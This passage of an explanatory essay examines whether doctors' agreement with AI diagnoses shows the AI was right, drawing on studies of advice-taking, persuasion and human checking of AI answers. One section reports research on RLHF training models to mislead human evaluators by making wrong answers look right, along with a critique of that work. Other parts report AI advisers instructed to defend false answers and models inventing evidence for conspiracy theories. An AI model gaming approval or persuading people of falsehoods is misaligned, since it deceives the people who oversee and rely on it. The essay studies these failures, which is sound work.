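|---|---|---|---|
| 11 least experienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | Nearly 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than not when the suggestion was wrong. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the researchers acknowledged a limitation in having no readings without AI for comparison. The least experienced radiologists' fall from 79.7% to 19.8% therefore compares their accuracy with right suggestions to their accuracy with wrong ones, and part of the gap may exist because right suggestions helped. If they would have scored 60% alone, for example,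 right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. Without the radiologists' own first answers, we also can't tell how much of the effect was anchoring and how much was deference.

The experiment is more useful as history than as a guide to current screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the AI was simulated, its error rate in the test set was far above that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the readings. Results from real screening are much more favourable. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the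 standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each image. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

These results are a good reason to use AI in screening, but they don't show that a radiologist's agreement is a good check on the AI. In the Swedish trial, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination and helped them detect suspicious findings. Both uses could improve screening even if radiologists were poor at recognising the AI's mistakes.

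Sánchez describes a small eye-tracking study that looked at the AI's mistakes and included the unaided readings that Dratsch and colleagues lacked. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may be a different size in ordinary screening. Still, the result suggests that "no cancer" from a reader who has seen the AI's all-clear can be weaker evidence than "no cancer" from the same reader working alone.

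### When a person changes her mind, and when someone else breaks the tie

If seeing the AI's answer contaminates a person's judgement, the natural remedy is to ask someone who hasn't seen it. The ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled can be used to compare this remedy with asking the original person to reconsider. Both methods start with a person whose own answer differed from the AI's.

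People who saw the AI's conflicting advice adopted it in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong. A second person who judged the same kind of disputed case without seeing any advice sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% of the cases where it was wrong. The last two columns of the table combine these rates with the AI's accuracy in the disputes, which was about 62%.

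| Who sided with the AI | When it was right | When it was wrong | Ratio for agreement | Chance the AI was right after agreement | Chance the AI was right after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the advice | 34% | 20% | 1.70 | 73% | 57% |
| A second person, without the advice | 71% | 53% | 1.34 | 68% | 50% |

A switch by the first person was a better sign that the AI was right than support from an independent tie-breaker. Part of the reason is that these were cases the first person had disputed. The first person and the AI usually agree on easy cases, so the disputed cases include many hard ones, and a hard case tends to mislead different people in the same way. If a scar from an old infection makes the AI diagnose active tuberculosis, it may well fool the next doctor who looks at the X-ray, even if she has never seen the AI's answer. Hiding the AI's answer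 prevents it from influencing her, but she is still looking at the same X-ray.

People's reluctance to give up an answer they already had explains the rest. Berger and colleagues use a method from signal detection theory that measures a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′) separately from their general willingness to accept advice. Applying their formula to the rates above gives a d′ of about 0.43 for people reconsidering their own answer and 0.48 for the independent second person. Both values are low and nearly equal. This suggests that the people who switched needed more persuading, which made their agreement rarer and somewhat stronger evidence that the advice was correct, but were not noticeably better at recognising good advice.

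Because of the same reluctance, their refusals provided almost no evidence that the AI was wrong. When people stuck to their own answer after seeing the AI's, the AI was still more likely to be right than they were. A refusal by the independent person lowered the AI's chances of being right further, from 62% to 50%.

The comparison between 1.70 and 1.34 is only approximate. In four of the ten datasets, different people worked with and without the AI, so Berger and colleagues had to compare the two groups to infer how many people would have switched. The averages also don't quite fit together. If second people sided with a wrong AI in 53% of disputes, tie-breaking should have made decisions about 30 points less accurate than those of unaided people whenever the AI was wrong, but the paper's estimate of that loss is 17 points. The data therefore give no reason to think that an independent tie-breaker's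 support is much stronger evidence than a switch, but they can't establish exactly how much weaker it is.

### The confirmation procedure and its cost

Berger and colleagues were mainly interested in accurate decisions. They recommend a procedure they call a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI answer separately. If their answers match, that answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. Using an independent second person worked very well for accuracy.

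This method beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, because the AI was right in most disagreements and tie-breakers sided with it far more often than people who received its advice switched to its answer. The weakest third of participants gained the most, about 8 points, while the strongest third gained about 2.

Some of the datasets also tested AI advice with explanations. The procedure was more accurate in 11 of 16 such comparisons and less accurate in three. All three came from a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. On their own, people were right only 51% of the time on this task, which is close to guessing, so their answers could contribute little as tie-breakers, even if they were independent.

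The procedure has two drawbacks. First, it needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving senior staff for this role, so that an experienced doctor would see only the patients on whom a junior colleague and the AI disagree. Second, when the AI was wrong, the procedure's final answers were about 12 points less accurate than those of people who received ordinary advice, because tie-breakers confirmed errors that stubborn people would have resisted. A clinic whose AI makes rare but dangerous mistakes might reasonably care more about accuracy in those cases than about average accuracy.

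Berger and colleagues combined answers that people had already given independently, so nobody in these datasets actually served as a tie-breaker. A real tie-breaker would know that a colleague and an AI had disagreed, which might make her more careful or lead her to guess which side the AI had taken.

### Whether asking first makes people stubborn

The main objection to asking for a first answer is that people may defend what they have written, and some evidence seems to support this. Sánchez recounts a trial in which access to GPT-4 barely changed the diagnostic scores of 50 physicians (76% with it and 74% without), although the model alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but they did not test this. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians scored slightly higher on average when the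 AI answered first than when they answered first.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, came closer to isolating the cause. They asked students to estimate the calories in various foods. One group wrote down an estimate, saw five estimates from other people and then gave a final answer. This group kept their original number 52.5% of the time, and their final answers were off by 76 calories on average. Another group saw six estimates without being told which food they were for, and their answers were off by 66 calories on average. Having an opinion of their own made people use other people's estimates less well, and this harm outweighed the benefit of knowing which food they were judging.

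In a follow-up experiment, a new group knew the food but did not write down an estimate before seeing the advice. If writing one down had made people stubborn, this group's final estimates should have been more accurate. Their average error was again 76 calories, so people seem to favour their own opinion whether or not they record it. A clinic that stopped asking doctors for a first answer would not necessarily make them more open-minded.

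This evidence doesn't cover important decisions that other people can see. The students worked alone at a computer on questions that matter little to most people, and Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel say that a wish to appear consistent could be powerful when opinions are public. A doctor has a reason to defend her first diagnosis if she thinks the director will judge her by how often she changes her mind. The clinic can reduce this pressure by keeping first answers out of performance reviews.

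There is also evidence that asking people for their own answer first protects them from bad advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which asking for a decision before showing the AI's advice was one of three measures that reduced acceptance of wrong recommendations more than simple explanations from the AI did. But in He and colleagues' own experiment with 249 people, those who overestimated their performance on logic questions relied on the AI too little. Whether answering first helps or hurts accuracy may therefore depend on how good people are compared with the AI, and on how accurately they judge this.

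Asking people for their own answers first is much better justified as a way to judge what their agreement is worth than as a way to improve decisions. If someone's first answer matches the AI's, the match can't be due to anchoring on the AI's answer in that case. A reluctant person's switch to the AI's answer can still be informative, as it was in Berger and colleagues' data. If doctors see the AI's diagnosis first, the clinic may gain a few points of accuracy, but it can no longer tell a doctor who already knew the answer from one who went along with the AI.

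In a random sample of cases, the clinic could ask for first answers before showing the AI's diagnosis, and in the rest it could show the diagnosis immediately. If the final diagnoses are less accurate in the sample, the difference is an estimate of how much asking first reduces accuracy.

For the first answers to be worth recording, the AI must not see them, since its output can change to match a doctor's list. Doctors must also take them seriously. A busy doctor who knows that the AI's diagnosis is one click away may type the first thing that comes to mind, and her later switch to the AI's diagnosis would then not be a real change of mind. One safeguard is to withhold the AI's diagnosis in a few randomly chosen cases until the doctor has committed to a final answer, so that she can never count on it to catch a careless first guess.

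These cases would also help show whether using the AI gradually changes people's first answers. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose colds, influenza and dengue fever with an AI tool, and noticed that repeated use could influence the answers people gave before seeing its advice. A doctor who has watched an AI diagnose tuberculosis for a year may start to suspect tuberculosis more readily. Her first answer would still come before the AI's, but it would no longer be fully independent of it. The director could compare her early and later first answers with laboratory results to check whether she has begun to make the AI's typical mistakes before seeing its advice.

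## Comparing agreement with right and wrong recommendations

The doctors' first answers show who switched to the AI's diagnosis, but not whether that diagnosis was right. To find out whether doctors switch more readily when the AI is right, the director needs to have the same AI argue for both right and wrong diagnoses, and count agreement with each separately. The clinic's doctors accept 95% of right diagnoses and 70% of wrong ones. This 25-point gap is the AI's truth advantage, which is how much more often it succeeds when arguing for a true answer than for a false one.

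The gap between the two acceptance rates doesn't by itself determine how strongly agreement supports a recommendation being correct. Doctors who accepted 30% of right diagnoses and 5% of wrong ones would also show a gap of 25 points, but their likelihood ratio would be 6 instead of 1.36. A useful report of such a test therefore gives both rates.

### Making the comparison fair

If an AI argues for whatever answer it thinks is right, it will mostly be wrong on hard cases, where people are also easier to mislead. Researchers avoid this by randomly assigning which answer the AI defends on each question. Half the doctors might hear it argue that a patient has tuberculosis, and the other half that the same patient has pneumonia. Both groups have the same case and the same adviser, so a difference in agreement should come from whether the diagnosis is true or from how well the AI can defend it.

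Studies of switching also need to record people's first answers and how confident they were in them. When a question has only two possible answers, everyone who switches to the true answer was wrong at first, and everyone who switches to the false one was right. If the people who were right at first were also more confident, they would switch less often, whatever the quality of the arguments.

Some people would also switch without hearing any argument, because they were guessing. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as (1 − confidence)/2, so someone with no confidence would switch half the time and someone certain would never switch. In their first experiment, this estimate averaged 40% on the question that mattered most, so a persuasion rate of 60% there would be only 20 percentage points above the rate expected from guessing.

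### Advisers with good and bad records

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people learn how reliable an AI adviser is. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. The researchers told it to defend a particular answer as persuasively as it could and allowed it to lie. The first four conversations gave the adviser a record of being right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's first answer.

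The experiments differed in several ways:

- In the first, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. The fifth question was one they had felt very unsure about, and the adviser argued for the true answer to about half of them.
- The second repeated this with 128 students who never learned the right answers.
- The third assigned 420 students at random to get feedback or not. The fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser was always arguing for a false answer.
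- The fourth gave feedback to everyone and compared AI advisers with human ones, using adults recruited online. It returned to arguing for true and false answers about equally often, this time on questions where participants felt confident.

The table shows how often people adopted the AI's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser previously always right | Previously right half the time | Previously always wrong |
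|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| Fourth | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |

People who received feedback relied much less on an adviser that had misled them, but the adviser's record made no significant difference to those who received none. The 48% in the third experiment is especially striking because these students had started with the right answer and felt almost certain of it.

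People's trust in the AI was high from the start. In the fourth experiment, the AI persuaded people in 83% of its first conversations with those who disagreed with it. Feedback mostly gave people a reason to trust it less.

People also did not always act on their doubts. In the first experiment, students rated the always-wrong adviser only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% had just adopted its last answer. In the second, students noticed that the always-right adviser made fewer mistakes than the others, but were no more likely to follow it. If a clinic asked its doctors how much they trust the AI, their answers could therefore be sensible but a poor guide to how they use its diagnoses.

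These conversations were short. In the first experiment they averaged 1.2 minutes of an allowed five, and participants earned no money for being right. The results are better evidence about a quick exchange with a chatbot than about a doctor who spends ten minutes on a patient she is responsible for.

### When true answers had an advantage

In the first experiment's final conversations, people switched to the adviser's answer 82% of the time when it was false and 76% of the time when it was true. The difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that false answers were more persuasive. But dividing the rate for true answers by the rate for false ones gives a likelihood ratio of 0.93, so an onlooker would have no reason to treat a switch as evidence that the adviser was right.

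When Jones and colleagues combined the first and final conversations from all four experiments, the AI did succeed more often when arguing for true answers (81% of the time) than for false ones (71%). Nearly all of this difference came from people who had been confident in their first answers. The next table gives the success rates their statistical model predicts at two levels of confidence, and adds the ratios those rates imply.

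| Confidence in first answer | Switched to a true answer | Switched to a false answer | Ratio for a switch | Ratio for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 1.28 | 0.58 |

A likely explanation is that people who are confidently right often know something that conflicts with the false answer. So for the director, a switch by a doctor who was sure of her first diagnosis is better evidence that the AI was right than a switch by one who was guessing. But the director shouldn't side with a doctor who refuses to switch just because she is confident, since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence in these experiments were wrong.

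Conversation also seems to have mattered. Some people in the third experiment got only a one-line message stating the supposedly correct answer. Among those who received no feedback, 25% accepted true messages that contradicted them in the first four rounds and 32% accepted false ones. The corresponding figures for conversations were 81% and 48%. The adviser's record could explain this gap, since the true answers all came from always-right advisers and the false ones from always-wrong advisers. That seems unlikely, because the record had no detectable effect on the final question. More plausibly, having to defend a false answer exposed some of its weaknesses.

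The fourth experiment suggests that this exposure works less well against an AI. Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, a ratio of about 2. The AI succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a ratio of about 1.2. The experiment was too small to establish that the two truth advantages really differ. If they do, one reason may be that the AI could argue competently for almost anything, while the human advisers often struggled to explain even a correct answer.

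### Planted errors and natural ones

In these experiments, the researchers planted errors by choosing answers they knew were wrong. Planting lets researchers have as many errors as they need, on questions they choose and whose right answers they know. The main worry is that an AI told to defend a wrong answer may behave differently from one that reached a wrong answer by mistake.

Jones and colleagues' AI advisers could have answered the questions correctly if asked, and they sometimes abandoned a false answer they had been assigned to defend. This happened in 8% of the conversations in which they were defending a false answer, but they abandoned a true answer in only one of 1,467 conversations. On a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, they gave up the false answer 54% of the time. When the researchers excluded conversations in which the AI abandoned its position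 from the combined analysis, the overall truth advantage shrank slightly and was no longer statistically significant, although the link with confidence remained.

The human advisers had each answered the questions before being told which side to take, so some of those who defended false answers believed them. In the final conversations, advisers defending a false answer persuaded 43% of their partners if they believed it and 26% if they had originally chosen the true answer. The samples are small, but the difference suggests that sincere mistakes are harder to resist than assigned ones. If the same holds for AI systems, a test with planted errors will overstate how well people catch errors.

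A planted error can also be too obvious. If the clinic's AI attributed two months of coughing to a broken wrist, every doctor would reject the diagnosis, and the likelihood ratio would look excellent. The errors that matter are the ones the AI actually makes, such as mistaking an old scar for active tuberculosis.

Natural errors are realistic by definition, and researchers who use them can be honest with participants. Recchia and colleagues, for example, told people that their AI assistant was right more often than wrong but far from perfect. But natural errors are rare and cluster on hard cases, so a low likelihood ratio might mean that people can't tell good arguments from bad, or only that the AI errs where everyone is ignorant. A psychologist would want to separate these explanations, but the director may not need to, because either way the ratio measures how strongly a doctor's agreement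 supports a recommendation when this AI makes its usual mistakes.

A compromise is to record an AI's genuine errors and show them to participants later. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, so a language model would probably make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of them wrong. After a first study with the live model, the researchers showed people its recorded wrong answers, so everyone who received advice saw a mistake the model had made without being told to.

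Among people who earned nothing for accuracy, those without the AI correctly answered 27.5% of the questions and those with it 9.2%. Average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the study that measured it. People could always decline to answer, but few did once they had the AI. In one study, the share of questions left unanswered fell from 44% to 3%.

The drop in accuracy means that the AI led some people to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right. In a later study, people gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, with a reminder beside every question. They consulted the AI less and were right more often, 16% of the time instead of 11%. But they still left only 8% of questions unanswered, compared with 41% for people who had the same incentives and no AI.

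Nearly all of the advice was wrong, so these experiments can't show whether people would have followed correct advice more often. They do show that some agreement comes from people who had no opinion before they saw the advice, which a test can easily miss. If the clinic's form makes every doctor enter a diagnosis, a doctor who has no idea will look the same as one who has reached a view. An "unsure" option on the first answer would let the director see how much of the later agreement comes from doctors who had no view of their own.

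The clinic could copy this design by mixing diagnoses that its AI got wrong last year with diagnoses it got right. Doctors who never saw those patients would review both kinds, and the clinic would check their judgments against laboratory results. This is much safer than planting errors in the records of patients who are waiting for treatment. It is somewhat less realistic, though, because doctors who know that a case is old may take less care over it.

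### How many errors to plant and how to debrief

With only 20 wrong diagnoses, the director could not rule out that agreement was almost no evidence that a diagnosis was right. The table uses the same formula to show how much a larger sample of wrong diagnoses would reduce this uncertainty. It assumes that doctors still accept 70% of the wrong diagnoses and 95% of 80 right ones, and that the AI is right 80% of the time.

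| Wrong diagnoses in the test | 95% interval for the ratio | Probability that the AI is right after agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.01 to 1.82 | 80% to 88% |
| 50 | 1.12 to 1.64 | 82% to 87% |
| 100 | 1.18 to 1.56 | 83% to 86% |
| 200 | 1.22 to 1.51 | 83% to 86% |

About 100 wrong diagnoses would be a reasonable target for this clinic, since doubling that number would add little. They should come from many cases and go to many doctors. If a hundred doctors all judged the same misdiagnosed X-ray, the clinic would learn very little about the AI's other errors.

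The share of errors in the test doesn't have to match the AI's real error rate, because the likelihood ratio is calculated from separate agreement rates for right and wrong recommendations. But a high share of errors can change how people behave. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, which gave people feedback, the AI won 90% of final conversations after a perfect record and 55% after being wrong half the time. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the figures were 90% and 88%. A clinic that withholds the right answers until the end of the test can therefore probably plant a fairly high share of errors.

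The director would be wise to check this, since doctors may notice errors that students would miss. She or he could give some doctors a set with one error in five, the AI's rate in the clinic's original 100 cases, and others a set in which half the diagnoses are wrong. If both groups accept wrong diagnoses at the same rate, the director can safely use the set with more errors. If they don't, the test needs the realistic rate of one in five, and the director would need about 500 judgements to get 100 of wrong diagnoses.

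Withholding the answers makes a proper debriefing more important. Jones and colleagues warned participants in the consent form that the study involved some deception. Afterwards, they told participants that the adviser was an AI instructed to defend particular answers, and gave them the right answer to every question. Doctors need at least this much debriefing, because a persuasive false explanation of an X-ray could affect how they read the next one.

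A good debriefing also explains what was wrong with the arguments. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had an AI persuade people to believe conspiracy theories, then told them the AI had misled them and used a second AI conversation to rebut its false claims. In their first study, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 during the misleading conversation and fell by 19.2 during the correction, ending about 6 points below where it started. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10.

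Some of the effect might last without a correction. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, contacted people five to ten months after an AI had argued with them about British policy. An initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

### Contested beliefs

In experiments by Costello and colleagues, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for it or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true, so when the AI argued against a theory, it was nearly always arguing for the truth.

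On average, the AI was about equally persuasive whether it argued for or against the theory. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when arguing against it. The standard version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9 points. The difference between arguing for and against was not statistically significant in either study.

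Large changes of mind, however, were more common when the AI was almost certainly right. In the first study, 16% of people moved at least 40 points towards the AI's side when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Later studies found the same tendency, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

The limits of the scale may explain part of the gap. Belief started at 55 on average, and anyone who started above 60 had no room to rise by 40 points. The reported averages suggest that this applied to roughly a third of participants, while only about a tenth started too low to fall by 40. Allowing for this, large shifts towards the truth still seem to have been more common. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a doctor who switches from being nearly certain of pneumonia to being nearly certain of tuberculosis provides better evidence that the AI was right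 than one who moves from slightly doubtful to slightly convinced.

People's opinions of the arguments would have been a poor guide to whether the AI was right. Participants rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted a conspiracy theory (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8), and said they heard more new information from it. A false theory may well seem more informative because invented evidence is new to the listener.

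When the AI was told to use only accurate arguments, arguing for a theory raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, the AI did not do so, and often argued against it instead. When it did promote the theory, it still had about two-thirds of its earlier effect, partly because it selected true facts that pointed to a false conclusion. A doctor who checked each of an AI's statements and found them all correct could be misled in the same way.

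The last study compared four newer models, all of which were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 were persuasive both for and against the theories. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief in them fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

Refusals like these make an AI's recommendations more trustworthy, but they don't make people better at judging them. In the clinic's calculation, they raise the odds before agreement and leave the likelihood ratio unchanged. They also help only with claims the AI can recognise as false, so an AI that mistakes a scar for tuberculosis has no reason to refuse to argue for that diagnosis.

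The same study found a much clearer truth advantage in what people were willing to post publicly. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. When the AI argued for the theory, willingness to post in favour rose by at most 9 points with any of the four models. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful when a false statement could damage their reputation. If so, asking a doctor whether she would defend the diagnosis in front of her colleagues might catch more errors than asking whether she agrees, though no one has tested this with diagnoses.

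### Why more facts can win more agreement

Research on political persuasion helps explain why people respond so similarly to true and false arguments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied conversations between 76,977 people in Britain and 19 language models on 707 political issues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Most of these issues have no established correct answer, but the researchers could still check the more than 466,000 factual claims that the models made.

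The models were most persuasive when their messages made many factual claims. Telling a model to focus on information made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Focusing on information also worked better than storytelling or appealing to people's moral values. Each additional factual claim was associated with an average of 0.3 more points of attitude change.

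Accuracy often fell as persuasion rose. When one version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told another model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy more likely fell because a model that makes many claims runs out of good ones.

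The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support this account. Across the AI and human persuaders they compared, the number of factual claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People were also very bad at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (0.05). Emphatic wording partly accounted for the AI's advantage in Liu and colleagues' quiz, but it did not explain the AI's advantage here, since the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders.

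If listeners respond to the number of claims and can't tell which are true, an AI that makes more claims will win more agreement with both its right and wrong recommendations. At the clinic, this would push both acceptance rates towards 100% and the likelihood ratio towards 1. Limiting how much the AI can write might help. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human message length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no more persuasive than expert debaters. They did not test whether shorter messages made people better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, so the clinic would have to measure that itself.

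### Training an AI to win agreement

So far, the clinic's doctors have been judging an AI that nobody trained on their judgements. Suppose its developer now starts using their decisions as feedback, rewarding the AI each time a doctor accepts a diagnosis. The doctors currently accept 90 diagnoses out of 100, and after the training they accept 94. This could have happened in two very different ways:

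- The AI became more accurate. If doctors still accept 95% of right diagnoses and 70% of wrong ones, its accuracy must have risen from 80% to 96%.
- The AI became more convincing when wrong. If its accuracy is still 80%, doctors might now accept 18 of the 20 wrong diagnoses instead of 14. The likelihood ratio has then fallen from 1.36 to 1.06, and a doctor's agreement raises the probability that the AI is right only from 80% to 81%.

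The reward is the same in both cases, so training doesn't inherently favor the first. The outcome depends on which is easier for the AI to learn. When it can't find the right diagnosis, it may still be able to learn to make a wrong one look right.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is an influential demonstration of this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a "reward model" to predict human ratings, then training a language model to score well with it. The researchers trained a small model this way to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They had too few human ratings to do the same for a second model, which wrote computer programs, so they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, much like the checks that human reviewers tended to run.

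People then judged answers from before and after the training, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but approval rose by 6 to 9 points on the reading questions and by 14 on the programs. The paper's best-known figures are for "false positives", meaning wrong answers that people judged to be right:

| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Increase |
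|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, reward based on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's abstract are in percentage points, and the relative increases are about 59% and 62%. The researchers counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be due to a change in which questions it failed. Reviewers also didn't seem to be trying less hard, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

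Later work has seriously weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. The figures of 24.1 and 18.3 points therefore shouldn't serve as estimates of the effect of ordinary training.

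In an online version of their critique, the critics agree that optimising for human feedback clearly creates incentives to mislead people, and that this has happened in practice. The size of the effect under normal conditions remains uncertain.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect with a different method. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had openly available language models generate at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one with the highest predicted effect. This made the models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The result concerns political attitudes, so it doesn't show how a likelihood ratio would change, but it does show that selecting for persuasion can make an AI both more convincing and less accurate.

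The clinic's director should therefore ask whether the AI's developer trains it on doctors' approvals. If so, a likelihood ratio measured before an update may be too high afterwards, and the director needs to measure it again with cases the developer has never used for training. Where possible, it is better to reward the AI for matching laboratory results. Wen and colleagues found that models they trained on correct answers misled people much less often when wrong, although Chandna and colleagues' criticisms are a reason for caution about that comparison too.

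## Checking whether more time, research or explanation helps

A clinic that finds its doctors' agreement with the AI to be weak evidence could try to strengthen it by allowing twenty minutes per patient instead of ten, asking doctors to research each diagnosis, or having the AI explain its reasoning. These changes make agreement more informative only if they widen the gap between how often doctors accept right diagnoses and how often they accept wrong ones.

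Suppose the AI starts explaining its diagnoses, and the doctors then accept 99% of the right ones and 85% of the wrong ones, up from 95% and 70%. They would probably feel more confident. Their accuracy would hardly change, since in 100 cases they would accept about three more right diagnoses and three more wrong ones. But the likelihood ratio would fall from 1.36 to 1.16, and the director would miss this by looking only at confidence and accuracy.

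### Twenty minutes of research per question

Recchia and colleagues tested whether research helps people judge an AI's answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first gave a probability for each option. Then they read an answer and supporting argument from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions, and revised their probabilities. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without any other AI, and gave a final probability.

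Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For a Lojban translation, it suggested looking up the two verbs that distinguished the options. This guidance did not help, as people who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Someone who copied GPT-4 would have scored 75%. Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the original questions without seeing any AI answer, and they averaged 73% too. Two of the ten outscored all 106 people who had the AI's help, but two others did little better than guessing, so the average for such a small group is imprecise.

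Doing research helped people tell right answers from wrong ones somewhat. Without the guidance, the odds they gave to GPT-4's answer typically grew about twice as much when it was right as when it was wrong. With the guidance, they grew about 1.6 times as much. But people became more confident in GPT-4's answer during the research even when it was wrong. A clinic that judged the research by how sure people felt afterwards would have counted it as a success whether the answer was right or wrong.

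Paying for right answers didn't solve the problem. The last 39 participants could earn $15 for each right answer and could research for longer than 20 minutes. Few took the extra time, and they too became more confident in wrong answers.

### Treating the absence of contradiction as confirmation

Participants' notes help explain why. One participant researching a wrong medical answer found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. Others reasoned similarly.

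Finding no evidence against an answer is some evidence that it is right, but how strong depends on how likely the search was to expose a mistake. Suppose a doctor is 80% confident in an AI's diagnosis, and her search turns up conflicting evidence in 5% of cases where the diagnosis is right and 30% of cases where it is wrong. Finding no conflict then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.70, or 1.36, and should raise her confidence only to 84%. If the search exposed 90% of wrong diagnoses, with the same 5% rate for right diagnoses, the ratio would be 9.5 and her confidence should rise to 97%.

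GPT-4's guidance seems to have led to weak searches. When GPT-4 answered a question wrongly, experts thought only 39% of the research questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Many would also have taken a long time to research properly. A participant could follow several of them and find nothing wrong without learning much about whether GPT-4's answer was correct.

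People who weigh evidence correctly should not, on average, become more confident in wrong answers. An individual who finds no sign of an error can reasonably become more confident, but others in the group should find such signs and lose confidence. In the example above, if ten doctors each research a wrong diagnosis, seven should find nothing and rise from 80% to 84% confidence, while three should find a conflict and fall to 40%. Their average confidence should drop to about 71%. The rise in confidence among Recchia and colleagues' participants suggests that they gave too much weight to finding nothing, or too little to the conflicts they found. Another possible explanation is that online sources were more misleading on these questions than participants had reason to expect.

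People's choices about what to test can also bias their evidence. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to choose which of 60 fictitious patients to treat with an experimental drug. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered in both groups. The physicians saw each outcome immediately, so they could have discovered this.

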